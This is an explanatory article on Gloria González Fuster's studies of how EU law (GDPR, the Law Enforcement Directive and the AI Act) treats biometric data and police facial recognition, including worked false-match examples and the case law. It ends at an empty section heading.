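# Gloria González Fuster on biometrics, facial recognition and remote identification in EU law

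## The author, her two studies and the laws they examine

Biometric technologies measure a person's body or behaviour, most often the face, fingerprints, iris or voice, and turn the measurement into data that a computer can compare or sort. Automated systems of this kind appeared in the 1960s, according to *Biometric Technology*, a brief from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases. Three EU laws now govern most of their use: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) and the AI Act.

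Gloria González Fuster, a scholar of data protection law in Brussels, wrote two studies for the European Parliament, one on AI in policing (2020) and one on biometrics (2021), the second with Michalina Nadolna Peeters. Her central argument is that EU law protects biometric data mainly when they are used to identify a person, and so misses techniques that judge people or sort them into groups without identifying them. Both studies were published before the AI Act was adopted, so some of what she criticised has since changed.

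### González Fuster and the two studies

Gloria González Fuster was an associate professor at the law faculty of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in November 2026 and director of its research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS), according to her LSTS staff page, *Gloria González Fuster*. Other university pages call her a research professor. She came to law from journalism and languages, and received her doctorate in 2013 for a thesis on how the protection of personal data became a fundamental right in the EU. In VUB's profile *In my ideal world*, she says she studies how legal systems deal with data and AI. She does this by reading court rulings and following legislative debates, and says she is equally committed to working with other disciplines, such as computer science and sociology.

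The Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs requested the 2020 study, and the Parliament's policy department for citizens' rights commissioned it, according to a notice from LSTS. In *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement*, González Fuster (2020) examined how AI in policing and criminal justice affects the rights guaranteed by EU law. She covered predictive policing, facial recognition, the criminal courts and border control, so only part of the study concerns biometrics. She did desk research, drawing on legislation, policy papers, and reports by regulators, academics, companies and campaign groups. She tested no software, and her evidence of errors or bias comes from other people's work. According to a disclaimer, the opinions are the author's own responsibility and do not necessarily represent the Parliament's official position.

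Part of her complaint in 2020 was that EU institutions had discussed AI regulation as a matter for the Digital Single Market, the programme for a common European market in digital goods and services, and had brought up the police late, if at all. She recommended that legislators first look for gaps in the existing rules on police data and then consider special rules for certain practices.

*Person identification, human rights and ethical principles* (González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters, 2021) examines the proposal for an AI regulation that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 21 April 2021. The two authors finished the 68-page manuscript that December for STOA, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. According to the abstract, which LSTS reproduces, the study reviews legal concepts and controversies and ends with policy options. It takes three notions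 from the proposal: remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance; biometric categorisation, which means sorting them into groups such as age or sex; and emotion recognition. The study found gaps in the Commission's approach to each.

According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the resulting options included an explicit ban on certain uses of live facial recognition and equal treatment of identification from live images and from recordings. The authors also wanted a better way to add new kinds of AI system to the high-risk list later.

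All of this concerns the Commission's text. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated over that text until December 2023 and changed it. An objection from 2021 may or may not still apply to the adopted Act, and the only way to tell is to compare the two texts.

González Fuster does not seem to have made that comparison in print. None of the recent entries on VUB's research portal has biometrics in its title. The closest are a one-page 2025 conference abstract on digital rights and inferences about gender, a 2024 video interview in Santiago de Chile about the AI Act, and a September 2025 panel talk on how regulators should coordinate under the Act. The abstract is close in theme to the 2021 study, since a system that guesses people's gender sorts them without needing to know who they are.

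### How face recognition works

A face recognition system starts with an image from a live camera, a recording or a photograph on file. Software finds the face, straightens it and crops away the rest.

A neural network, a program that engineers have tuned on very many example photographs, then converts the cropped face into a template. This is a list of numbers, typically several hundred of them. No single number stands for the length of a nose or the distance between the eyes. The tuning simply pushes two photographs of one person towards similar lists and photographs of different people towards dissimilar ones. Engineers call the making and storing of a reference template enrolment. A different study for the Parliament, which the journal eucrim's *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* summarises, located the main ethical problem of biometric identification at this point,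 because a physical feature of a human being there becomes digital data. (That criticism is not González Fuster's, though the two studies are easy to confuse.)

In the third step the system compares the new template with a stored one and calculates a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Two photographs of the same person almost never score 1, because light, angle, age and expression change the numbers.

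Somebody therefore has to set the match threshold, the similarity score at which the system reports a match. A low threshold produces more false matches, in which the system takes two different people for one, while a high threshold produces more misses, in which it fails to recognise someone it has on file. No setting removes both errors. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #92 Eyes on the Watchers* (2025), a report of a session on police use held by a network of civil liberties organisations, accordingly describes the technology as probabilistic and prone to error.

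Systems use these steps for verification and identification. Verification, or authentication, compares one face with one record to check that a person is who they claim to be. *Biometrics* (2021), a report by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, gives as examples a phone that unlocks for its owner and PARAFE, the French border gates that compare a traveller with the template in the passport. Identification compares one face with many records to find out who the person is. Police do this when they search a crowd for wanted people, and the people in the crowd need not take part or even know it is happening.

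The University of Oviedo's *Facial Recognition as a Security Tool* (2025) ties this difference to consent, on the grounds that users mostly accept verification voluntarily and their consent makes it lawful. This reasoning works well enough for a phone, but it is much less convincing for workplace monitoring, which the text also counts as verification, because an employee who needs the job cannot easily refuse.

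The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential Biometrics* adds another type, inference, in which a system deduces a state such as an emotion or a characteristic such as age. The software needs no database of known faces. It passes the image to a classifier, which returns a label like "angry" or "aged 30 to 40" instead of a name. Lawne writes in *Biometrics in the EU* that the makers of such technologies now claim to read emotions and personality traits from physical features alone. González Fuster thinks the law overlooks these uses, whether or not the claims are true.

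### Why a low error rate still produces many false alerts

Identification multiplies errors in a way that verification does not, and some invented but plausible figures can illustrate the difference. A system with a false match rate of one in a million wrongly accepts one in every million comparisons between different people. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to his face gets one comparison, so he has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it.

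Now connect the same system to a camera in a railway station, with a watchlist of 1,000 wanted people. The system compares every passer-by with all 1,000 records. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Suppose that 100,000 people walk through in a day, that 20 of them are on the list, and that the system recognises 90% of those 20. The police receive 18 correct alerts. They also receive about 100 false ones, from the 99,980 people who are not on the list. Only some 15% of the alerts point to the right person. With a watchlist of 10,000 names and the same 20 wanted people in the crowd, the false alerts rise to about 995 and the share of correct ones drops below 2%.

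A higher threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more wanted people. If it cuts the false match rate to a tenth and the recognition rate to 70%, the original watchlist yields about 10 false alerts and 14 correct ones, and the system misses six wanted people instead of two.

Most of the problem arises because wanted people are rare in a crowd. Suppose the police use the first system on 1,000 people in custody, half of whom are on file. It recognises 450 of the 500 on file and produces, on average, half a false match among the other 500. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without knowing how long the list is and who is being scanned. Real systems are also more complicated than this example, because their errors are not independent and vary with the camera, the light and the group a person belongs to.

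An officer who checks each alert can discard many of the false ones before anyone is harmed, but this safeguard sometimes fails. González Fuster mentions a man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

### Whom the three laws bind

The GDPR is the EU's general law on personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. The EU adopted it in 2016 and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds companies, public bodies and other organisations that handle such data, including organisations outside the EU that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces falls under it. EU institutions have a separate regulation.

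The LED, also from 2016, covers the police, prosecutors and other competent authorities when they process personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. Because it applies according to purpose as well as institution, a police force follows the LED when it searches for a suspect's face but the GDPR when it runs its payroll. The LED is a directive, so member states had to pass national laws to implement it by May 2018, and these laws differ from country to country.

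This division underlies one of the more useful points in the 2020 study. González Fuster argued that the GDPR often does not apply in police matters, although debates on AI regulation tended to treat it as the baseline for everyone. Where it does apply, she added, its Article 23 lets EU and national laws restrict people's rights in order to fight crime. The LED offers similar but not identical safeguards and also allows restrictions. She concluded that nobody should assume data protection law protects people well enough against automated decisions by the police. Her account of which law applies when is hard to fault, but desk research can only partly measure how much protection is missing in practice.

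The AI Act regulates AI systems, whether or not they process personal data, and applies alongside the other two laws. A party's duties under the Act depend on its role. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's overview, lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A company that develops and sells a face-matching system is a provider, and a police force that uses it is a deployer. The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules started to apply later.

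### The AI Act's risk levels and timetable

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices at the top level, unacceptable risk, which the Act prohibits. Four of the nine concern biometrics:

- untargeted scraping of the internet or of CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and in education
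- biometric categorisation that deduces certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, a ban with exceptions

High-risk systems are legal, but those who make and use them must meet duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition systems are high-risk when they are not banned. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties. For example, people using a chatbot must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets no specific duties for minimal-risk systems, which make up most AI.

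The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, and from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including all four on biometrics |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, on governance and on most penalties |
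| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

The last two dates are new. The National Law Review notes that under the original Act, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by sixteen months. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

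Its recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states as reasons. The standards matter because a provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

As of December 2026, the bans are in force, but because of the delay, police forces using remote identification systems that the bans don't cover have another year before the high-risk duties begin. Until then, the main EU limits on those systems come from data protection law, and these limits depend heavily on what counts as biometric data.

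## What counts as biometric data, and how far the law protects them

The GDPR, the LED and the AI Act all define biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" and relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial images and fingerprints are the standard examples. The GDPR and the LED also require that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The Commission copied this condition into its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but the legislators removed it before adopting the Act. Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues (2024) trace the wording from one text to the next in *AI Act’s ripple effect on biometric data*.

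| Text | Definition | Must the data allow or confirm unique identification? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (2016) | Article 4(14) | Yes |
| LED (2016) | Article 3(13) | Yes, in the same words |
| AI Act proposal (2021) | Article 3(33) | Yes, in the same words |
| AI Act (2024) | Article 3(34) | No |

Article 9 of the GDPR treats biometric data as a special category, with extra protection, only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. Article 10 of the LED has the same condition. Data that can identify someone may therefore meet the definition of biometric data but not get the extra protection, because they are used for something else. A shop that turns faces into templates to recognise banned customers falls under Article 9. If its software only estimates customers' ages, the biometric clause of Article 9 does not apply, and the shop can rely on an ordinary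 legal basis such as its legitimate interests.

Lawyers disagree about whether verification counts as unique identification. On a narrow reading, Article 9 covers only searches among many people, which leaves out a phone that checks its owner's face. González Fuster took the wider view in 2020, writing that data processed for either identification or authentication deserve special protection. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, took the same view in 2023, and Sumer and colleagues report that Spain's authority followed it.

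### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Portraits in a staff directory are therefore ordinary personal data, but they become biometric data if the employer runs them through face recognition software. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but don't bind them.

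A police photograph can undergo this change years after it is taken. González Fuster discusses *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom*, a February 2020 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. The case concerned a convicted person whose DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph the police had kept. At first the police apparently could not search their photographs by face, but later they could transfer them to another database that allowed it. The British government argued that keeping more data prevents more crime. The judges replied that this reasoning would in practice justify storing information on the whole population. They also objected that the police could keep the data indefinitely, however minor the offence, with no real possibility of review.

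She cites the case for its ruling on privacy, but it also shows a weakness in the EU definition. If extra protection begins only when the police process a picture for a face search, it comes too late to affect the decision to keep the picture. Sumer and colleagues make the more general objection that the purpose test protects people against identification, but not against central storage or later reuse by the police.

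The weakness may be smaller in policing than under the GDPR. The LED has no equivalent of recital 51, so photographs in police files arguably count as biometric data from the start. González Fuster treated the two laws alike on this point.

### Why the GDPR is a poor starting point for policing

González Fuster called the GDPR an "unsuited" starting point for policing, because it often does not apply there and, where it does, Article 23 allows restrictions. She observed that most member states had used Article 23, and gave Czech law as an example. It lets organisations postpone their duties under Articles 12 to 22 to protect criminal investigations if they notify the data protection authority, which courts do not have to do. Under the Czech law implementing the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), the police can refuse someone access to their own data if granting it would endanger police work,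 but must keep a record of the reasons for three years.

She also acknowledged that no official overview of these restrictions existed. Since a restriction has to be necessary and proportionate, we can infer little about how often people lose a right from the power to restrict it. Her point about Article 23 shows that protection is uncertain, which is enough for her conclusion, but it doesn't show that protection is usually missing.

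She added an annex comparing the LED's safeguards with the GDPR's, mainly on automated decisions. The table below sets out the main differences and the basic rules on sensitive data.

| Subject | GDPR | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Article 9: a ban with exceptions, including explicit consent | Article 10: allowed only where strictly necessary, with safeguards and a legal ground; consent is not one |
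| Decisions based solely on automated processing | Article 22: a right not to be subject to them, with exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent | Article 11: a ban on those with adverse legal or other significant effects, unless legislation authorises them |
| Sensitive data in such decisions | Only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Allowed with suitable safeguards |
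| Challenging such a decision | An explicit right | Only a mention in recital 38 |
| Information about the logic involved | Required | No equivalent |
| Right to object to processing | Article 21, for some legal bases | No equivalent |

On this comparison, the LED usually gives people less protection, especially when they want to find out what happened to them and contest it. It isn't weaker on every point, though. For example, Recital 38 calls for a ban on profiling that discriminates against people based on sensitive data.

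Articles 22 and 11 probably matter less for face recognition than their place in the annex suggests, because they apply to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If an officer examines a match and then decides whether to stop someone, neither article applies, at least if the officer really exercises judgement. Article 10 is therefore the more important safeguard. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the LED for having no clear ban on processing biometric data, even though the risks are greater when the police do it. But a strict necessity test can protect people more than a ban with many exceptions, if courts enforce it.

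### Consent at school and at work

Explicit consent is the best-known exception to the ban in Article 9, and two school cases in the 2020 study test it. In August 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor for a pilot project that used facial recognition to record pupils' attendance. The municipality had relied on consent, which the authority rejected because of the clear imbalance between the pupils and those running the system.

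In February 2020, an administrative court in Marseille struck down a regional council's decision to test facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net had brought the case with other associations. The court criticised the council for not assessing the impact beforehand, and found that neither pupils nor parents could consent freely, given their relationship with the schools.

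The GDPR worked in both cases, so González Fuster's doubts about it do not easily extend from policing to schools. She notes that the same Swedish authority allowed the police some uses of facial recognition. The cases also suggest that the LED's omission of consent is no great loss, since a suspect at a police station is even less able to refuse than a pupil.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (2026), has since given more detailed advice in a guide to biometric systems that control entry to buildings, published on 3 December 2026. According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), the authority stresses that special protection does not amount to a general ban. Consent can be valid if it is truly free, which depends especially on people having a real alternative, though not necessarily an identical one. In some sectors consent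 is not enough, and the authority wants the legislator to authorise particular uses and set safeguards.

The guide's approach to necessity is fairly accommodating to employers and other operators. The availability of a card or code does not by itself make a biometric system unnecessary, but the operator must check and document whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. Much depends on how honestly operators make that comparison, since a card that employees can lend to each other will often look less effective than a face scan.

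### How guidance and case law have strengthened the LED

In July 2020 González Fuster described the EDPB's work on police and justice as noticeably weak. She included a screenshot of the EDPB's web page for guidelines on the subject, which was empty. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on police facial recognition in May 2022 and the final text in April 2023, according to the version history in its *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2023).

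The EDPB's guidelines give police forces fairly concrete help. One annex is a template for judging how severely a system interferes with people's rights, as National Law Review's *EDPB adopts guidelines facial recognition area law enforcement* reports, and another contains hypothetical cases. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports that the EDPB considers it disproportionate to scrape images from the internet for a database, or to use facial recognition to investigate a riot. The EDPB considers automated border control and the identification of abducted children compatible with EU law. So González Fuster's complaint about missing guidance no longer holds for facial recognition. But the guidelines are not binding, and a police force that disagrees with the EDPB can wait for a court to decide.

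The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has done more to strengthen the LED. Its first major ruling on Article 10 arose from a tax fraud case in which the Bulgarian authorities accused V. S. of belonging to a criminal organisation. Bulgarian law provided for the police to collect biometric and genetic data from everyone in her position. In January 2023 the judges held that such systematic collection was incompatible with the enhanced protection that sensitive data require, according to the Court's press release, *The systematic collection of biometric and genetic data of any accused person* (2023). An accusation alone is not enough, because the police have to show that collection is strictly necessary in the individual case.

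The Bulgarian court then asked who has to make that assessment. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the police must make it themselves. If they don't, a judge whom they ask to enforce the collection cannot make up for the omission. This is sensible, because only the police know why they want the data.

Two further rulings concern storage. In another Bulgarian case, the Court rejected the general storage of convicted people's biometric and genetic data until their death. Digital Watch's *CJEU* reports that it did so because these people do not all present the same risk, and that national law must require periodic reviews of whether storage is still necessary. This reasoning is close to that in *Gaughran*. But in a Czech case of November 2025, the Court accepted that the police may decide to retain such data from people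 they suspect or have charged, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets law governing retention of biometric*.

These judgments weaken part of the 2020 argument. The LED still gives people fewer rights to be informed and to object than the GDPR does, but its rules on sensitive data now include a test that courts have used to reject national practice. The four rulings took years of litigation, and none of them concerns cameras that scan passers-by.

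### Harm without identification

Article 10 protects biometric data only when someone uses them to identify a person, so even a very strict reading does little for someone whom software has only classed as nervous, or as a woman of about thirty. The 2021 study centres on this gap. Its abstract, in LSTS's *New study on biometrics AI by STOA*, describes the effects as serious for democracy as well as for individual rights.

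A system can harm people without knowing who they are. If software judges a traveller suspicious, guards may pull her aside even if the software doesn't know her name. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar criticism of the Commission's text, objecting to "an outdated distinction between identification and classification", as quoted in Biometric Update's *The possibilities of biometric surveillance grow with unsettling questions critics allege*.

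Data protection law arguably still protects such people. A recognisable face is personal data, so the general rules apply. Article 9 also protects information about ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, whatever its source. Sumer and colleagues point to a Court of Justice judgment of August 2022 on inferring sensitive facts from other data. A system that deduces ethnicity from faces may therefore fall under Article 9. But Article 9 does not list emotion, age or sex, so the 2021 thesis is strongest for systems that infer those.

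A separate study for the Parliament, *Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*, proposed a different remedy, a new legal category called "biometrics-based data". The study appeared in August 2021 at the request of two parliamentary committees, according to JD Supra's *European Parliament publishes briefing*. The Parliament included the category in its negotiating text of June 2023, where it covered data from the technical processing of bodily or behavioural "signals", such as facial expressions, pulse, voice or gait, whether or not the data could identify anyone. Sumer and colleagues consider "signals" broader than "characteristics". The Parliament's definition also did not require the data to be personal.

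By contrast, the options that Digital Policy Alert lists from González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters concern how to regulate or ban particular systems, and none is a new definition. Their approach makes it clearer to companies what they may not do. A new category would also cover techniques not yet invented, but it would have no effect until legislators attached duties to it.

The final Act followed a third route, which the Council had proposed in November 2022. It kept the term "biometric data" but dropped the identification condition. Kindt (2025), in *EU biometric data regulation*, explains that the legislators did this so the Act could regulate emotion recognition and categorisation systems. The European Union's *Recital 14* (2024) lists both uses alongside identification and authentication, but it also contains an instruction to interpret the term "in light of" the GDPR's definition. That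 instruction can hardly restore the identification condition, because the deletion would then have had no effect.

The AI Act and the GDPR now define biometric data differently. A camera that reads emotions may produce biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. Sumer and colleagues expect this to cause confusion and would prefer separate legislation with one harmonised definition.

The new definition only affects duties under the AI Act, which is the more serious problem for the people being filmed. As Kindt notes, the GDPR's definition still governs data protection. The Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so police can use it on suspects today without breaching the ban, and the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. Unless the software also identifies people or reveals something else on the list of sensitive data, only the LED's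 ordinary rules protect suspects, as they did when González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters wrote their study.

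## Facial recognition in public places and the exceptions for police

Before the AI Act, courts and data protection authorities decided case by case who could use facial recognition in public places, and their decisions varied widely. González Fuster collected several examples in 2020. The Belgian authority halted the use of facial recognition cameras at Brussels airport in Zaventem because there was no legal basis for it. Denmark's authority allowed a football club to scan people at its stadium entrance to identify those banned from matches. Some Spanish supermarkets had installed cameras, presumably to detect people under restraining orders.

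The Spanish cameras that González Fuster described in July 2020 were installed before the country's data protection authority acted. In 2021, the authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over such a facial recognition system.

González Fuster cites a 2019 ruling by the High Court of England and Wales that South Wales Police could lawfully compare live camera images with a watchlist. The list could include suspects, missing people and people sought for intelligence purposes. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in August 2020, a month after she finished her study, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras.

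### Clearview AI and the ban on scraping

Clearview AI, an American company, built a database by copying photographs from online platforms, some of which objected. A police officer uploads a picture of someone and gets images from the web that appear to match, though they may show someone else. In February 2020, journalists reported on leaked documents showing that the company had contracts with thousands of police forces, businesses and individuals, including some in Europe.

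Members of the European Parliament asked the EDPB about Clearview's service. In its reply of 10 June 2020, which González Fuster quotes, the EDPB said police may in some circumstances compare images with an official database established by law. It said using Clearview would be fundamentally different, because the police would share personal data with a private company outside the EU, which would search a mass of online photographs. The EDPB doubted that any EU or national law provided a legal basis for this.

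She also noted that Sweden's data protection authority was investigating whether public bodies had used Clearview. In February 2021 the authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using it, which shows that existing law could deal with the practice, at least after the fact.

The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping, in Article 5(1)(e), binds companies as well as public authorities. But its wording refers to building or enlarging a facial recognition database, so it is less clear whether a police force that only searches one breaks the ban. The EDPB's 2020 objection may be the safer argument against such a force. González Fuster's recommendations that year did not mention scraping.

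### From a cautious recommendation to three proposals

In a brief 2020 recommendation, González Fuster wrote that the issues facial recognition raises, above all when police use it live in public spaces, "demand urgent attention and possibly a specific response". She did not call for a ban. She also wanted legislators to consider rules for algorithmic decisions by the police more generally, and warned them against adopting a general AI framework that police exemptions would later cancel or seriously undermine.

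The Commission's proposal of April 2021 prohibited the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions, and required a court or an independent authority to approve each use. European Law Blog's *Pre-market requirements, prior authorisation and lex specialis* (2021) points out that "remote biometric identification" also covers recognition by voice or gait. The proposal classed post identification, which works from recordings, only as a high-risk use and did not require such approval for it.

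That left most existing police practice unaffected. According to ActuIA, a study for the Green group in the Parliament found in October 2021 that police in eleven EU countries already used facial recognition on recorded material in criminal investigations. The study forecast that eight more would follow.

González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters responded with three proposals on remote identification, as summarised by Digital Policy Alert:

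1. Ban certain uses of live facial recognition explicitly.
2. Regulate post identification in the same way as real-time identification.
3. Establish the necessary safeguards for real-time identification at EU level.

The third proposal would make little sense if they had wanted to ban all live use. Campaigners went further, and their list of demands on the EDPB's website includes a ban on remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, live or retrospective, by anyone and without exceptions.

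In October 2021 the Parliament also called for a permanent ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, in a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal matters adopted by 377 votes to 248. González Fuster had mentioned the draft resolution in 2020 as one of the few EU texts to deal directly with policing. The Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act, adopted in June 2023, would have banned real-time identification in public spaces by anyone, without exceptions. It would still have let police search recordings for a suspect in a serious crime if a judge approved beforehand.

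National governments wanted exceptions for the police. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes how the Parliament's negotiators came to consider allowing limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere. The final Act is therefore closer to the Commission's proposal than to the Parliament's position, although its conditions are stricter than those the Commission proposed.

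### When police may search a crowd live

Article 5(1)(h) lifts the ban on live identification by or for the police only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
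- to locate or identify someone suspected of one of sixteen listed types of crime, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

The third exception is narrower than in the 2021 proposal, which used a list of 32 types of crime from the rules on the European arrest warrant and a threshold of three years.

Having one of these purposes is not enough. Under paragraphs 2 to 7 of Article 5, the procedure is as follows.

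1. The member state must first pass a law that permits such searches. It may allow all three purposes, some of them or none, and it may set stricter conditions.
2. The police force assesses the system's impact on fundamental rights and registers it in an EU database. In urgent cases it may register the system afterwards.
3. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use, and must limit it to the time, area and people strictly necessary. In an urgent case the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request fails, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
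4. During the search, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the system's output alone.
5. The police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which checks compliance with the AI Act. Both report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures.

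Much depends on how precise the national law is. In September 2024, Germany's data protection authorities demanded a specific legal basis for such intrusive measures, according to Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT's role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify*. Biometric Update reports that the EDPB's police guidelines also require a law clear enough for people to understand when the authorities may act.

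Registration is of limited help to the public because police systems are recorded in a part of the database that only the Commission and certain authorities can see. González Fuster foresaw this type of difficulty in 2020, when she suggested that policing might need special governance mechanisms to make up for limited transparency. Prior approval of each use is one such mechanism, but it works only if judges examine requests closely.

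The legislators partly adopted the first of the three 2021 proposals. The Act explicitly bans live searches for petty thieves, for example. However, the Commission's text already contained a ban with exceptions, and the study's summary does not list the uses that its authors wanted to add. The ban covers only law enforcement, so it would not have settled the Danish or Spanish cases.

The third proposal also counts as partly adopted, and here the legislators went further. The final Act includes the impact assessment, the 24-hour limit and the duty to delete data, none of which was in the Commission's ban. But national law still governs how the police apply for approval and who supervises them, so the safeguards will differ from country to country.

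### Lighter rules for recordings

Under Article 26(10), police who use post identification to search for a suspect or a convicted person must ask for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. But they need no approval for the *initial* identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The article also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person.

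| | Live matching | Matching recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Crimes for which police may seek a suspect | Sixteen listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who approves a search | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge or an administrative authority subject to judicial review |
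| Latest time to request approval | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Within 48 hours, urgent or not |
| Approval for a first identification | Required | Not required |
| Start date | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The legislators therefore rejected the second proposal, equal treatment. But they narrowed the difference by adding an approval requirement for searches of recordings, which the Commission had not included.

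### The same suspect, live and the next day

Suppose two men rob a jewellery shop at gunpoint, and the police have a photograph of one of them. The police expect him to leave the city by train and want to compare the faces of everyone at the station with the photograph.

Armed robbery is on the Act's list. If it carries a long enough sentence and national law allows live facial recognition for it, the police can ask a judge to approve a search for a suspect at a train station on a particular evening. If they learn of his travel plans only minutes before the train leaves, they can start at once and request approval within 24 hours.

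Suppose the police don't search that evening, but run the same photograph against the station's recordings the next day to find out which train the man took. Since they already know whom they suspect, they need approval under Article 26(10), but they can ask for it up to 48 hours after they start. This search could go ahead even if the man had snatched a necklace alone and unarmed, in which case the live search would be illegal.

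The best argument for this difference is that police have less time to verify a live match. When a live system reports a match, officers may have a minute to decide whether to stop a man they believe is armed, and a mistake could endanger an innocent passenger. An analyst working the next day can compare the man's clothes, check other cameras and ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recital 32 of the Act gives much the same reason, citing the immediate effect of live systems and the limited opportunities for further checks.

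It is harder to argue that searching recordings affects fewer people. In this example both searches compare one photograph with every passenger's face. With 100,000 passengers and the earlier false match rate of one in a million, each produces 0.1 false matches on average. The police could also search several weeks of recordings to see where the man went and whom he met. That would reveal more about him, and scan more bystanders, than one evening of live matching.

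If the police don't know who the robber is, they may compare his face on the shop's camera footage with their own files. They scan no crowd, but if the files hold 600,000 faces, the same error rate gives an average of 0.6 false matches, six times as many as at the station. This search is also the most likely to be exempt from approval, because it is an initial identification.

*Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, describes one such search that went wrong. The police compared a photograph taken at a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces, and a criminal investigation of an innocent person followed, even though the police had time to check the match. epicenter.works complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully.

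The European Court of Human Rights considered both techniques in *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023). Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. According to Glukhin, the police used facial recognition to identify him from pictures on the messaging service Telegram, then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him on the underground. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration. The European Court held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It required a high level of justification for facial recognition and the highest level for live use.

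*Glukhin* therefore partly supports both sides, because it favours a stricter test for live searches, but the judges also objected to identification from existing pictures, which can discourage people from protesting just as a live camera can.

On balance, equal treatment is most convincing for searches of whole crowds. The need for quick decisions justifies extra precautions before officers stop someone, but it does not explain why police should be able to search a recording of 100,000 people for any offence. It would be better to base the main safeguards on the number of people scanned than on the time of the search. The rules for identifying a single face from a crime scene could then be simpler, although the Austrian case suggests that they should still require outside approval or at least a strict check of the match.

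### Why police want live searches

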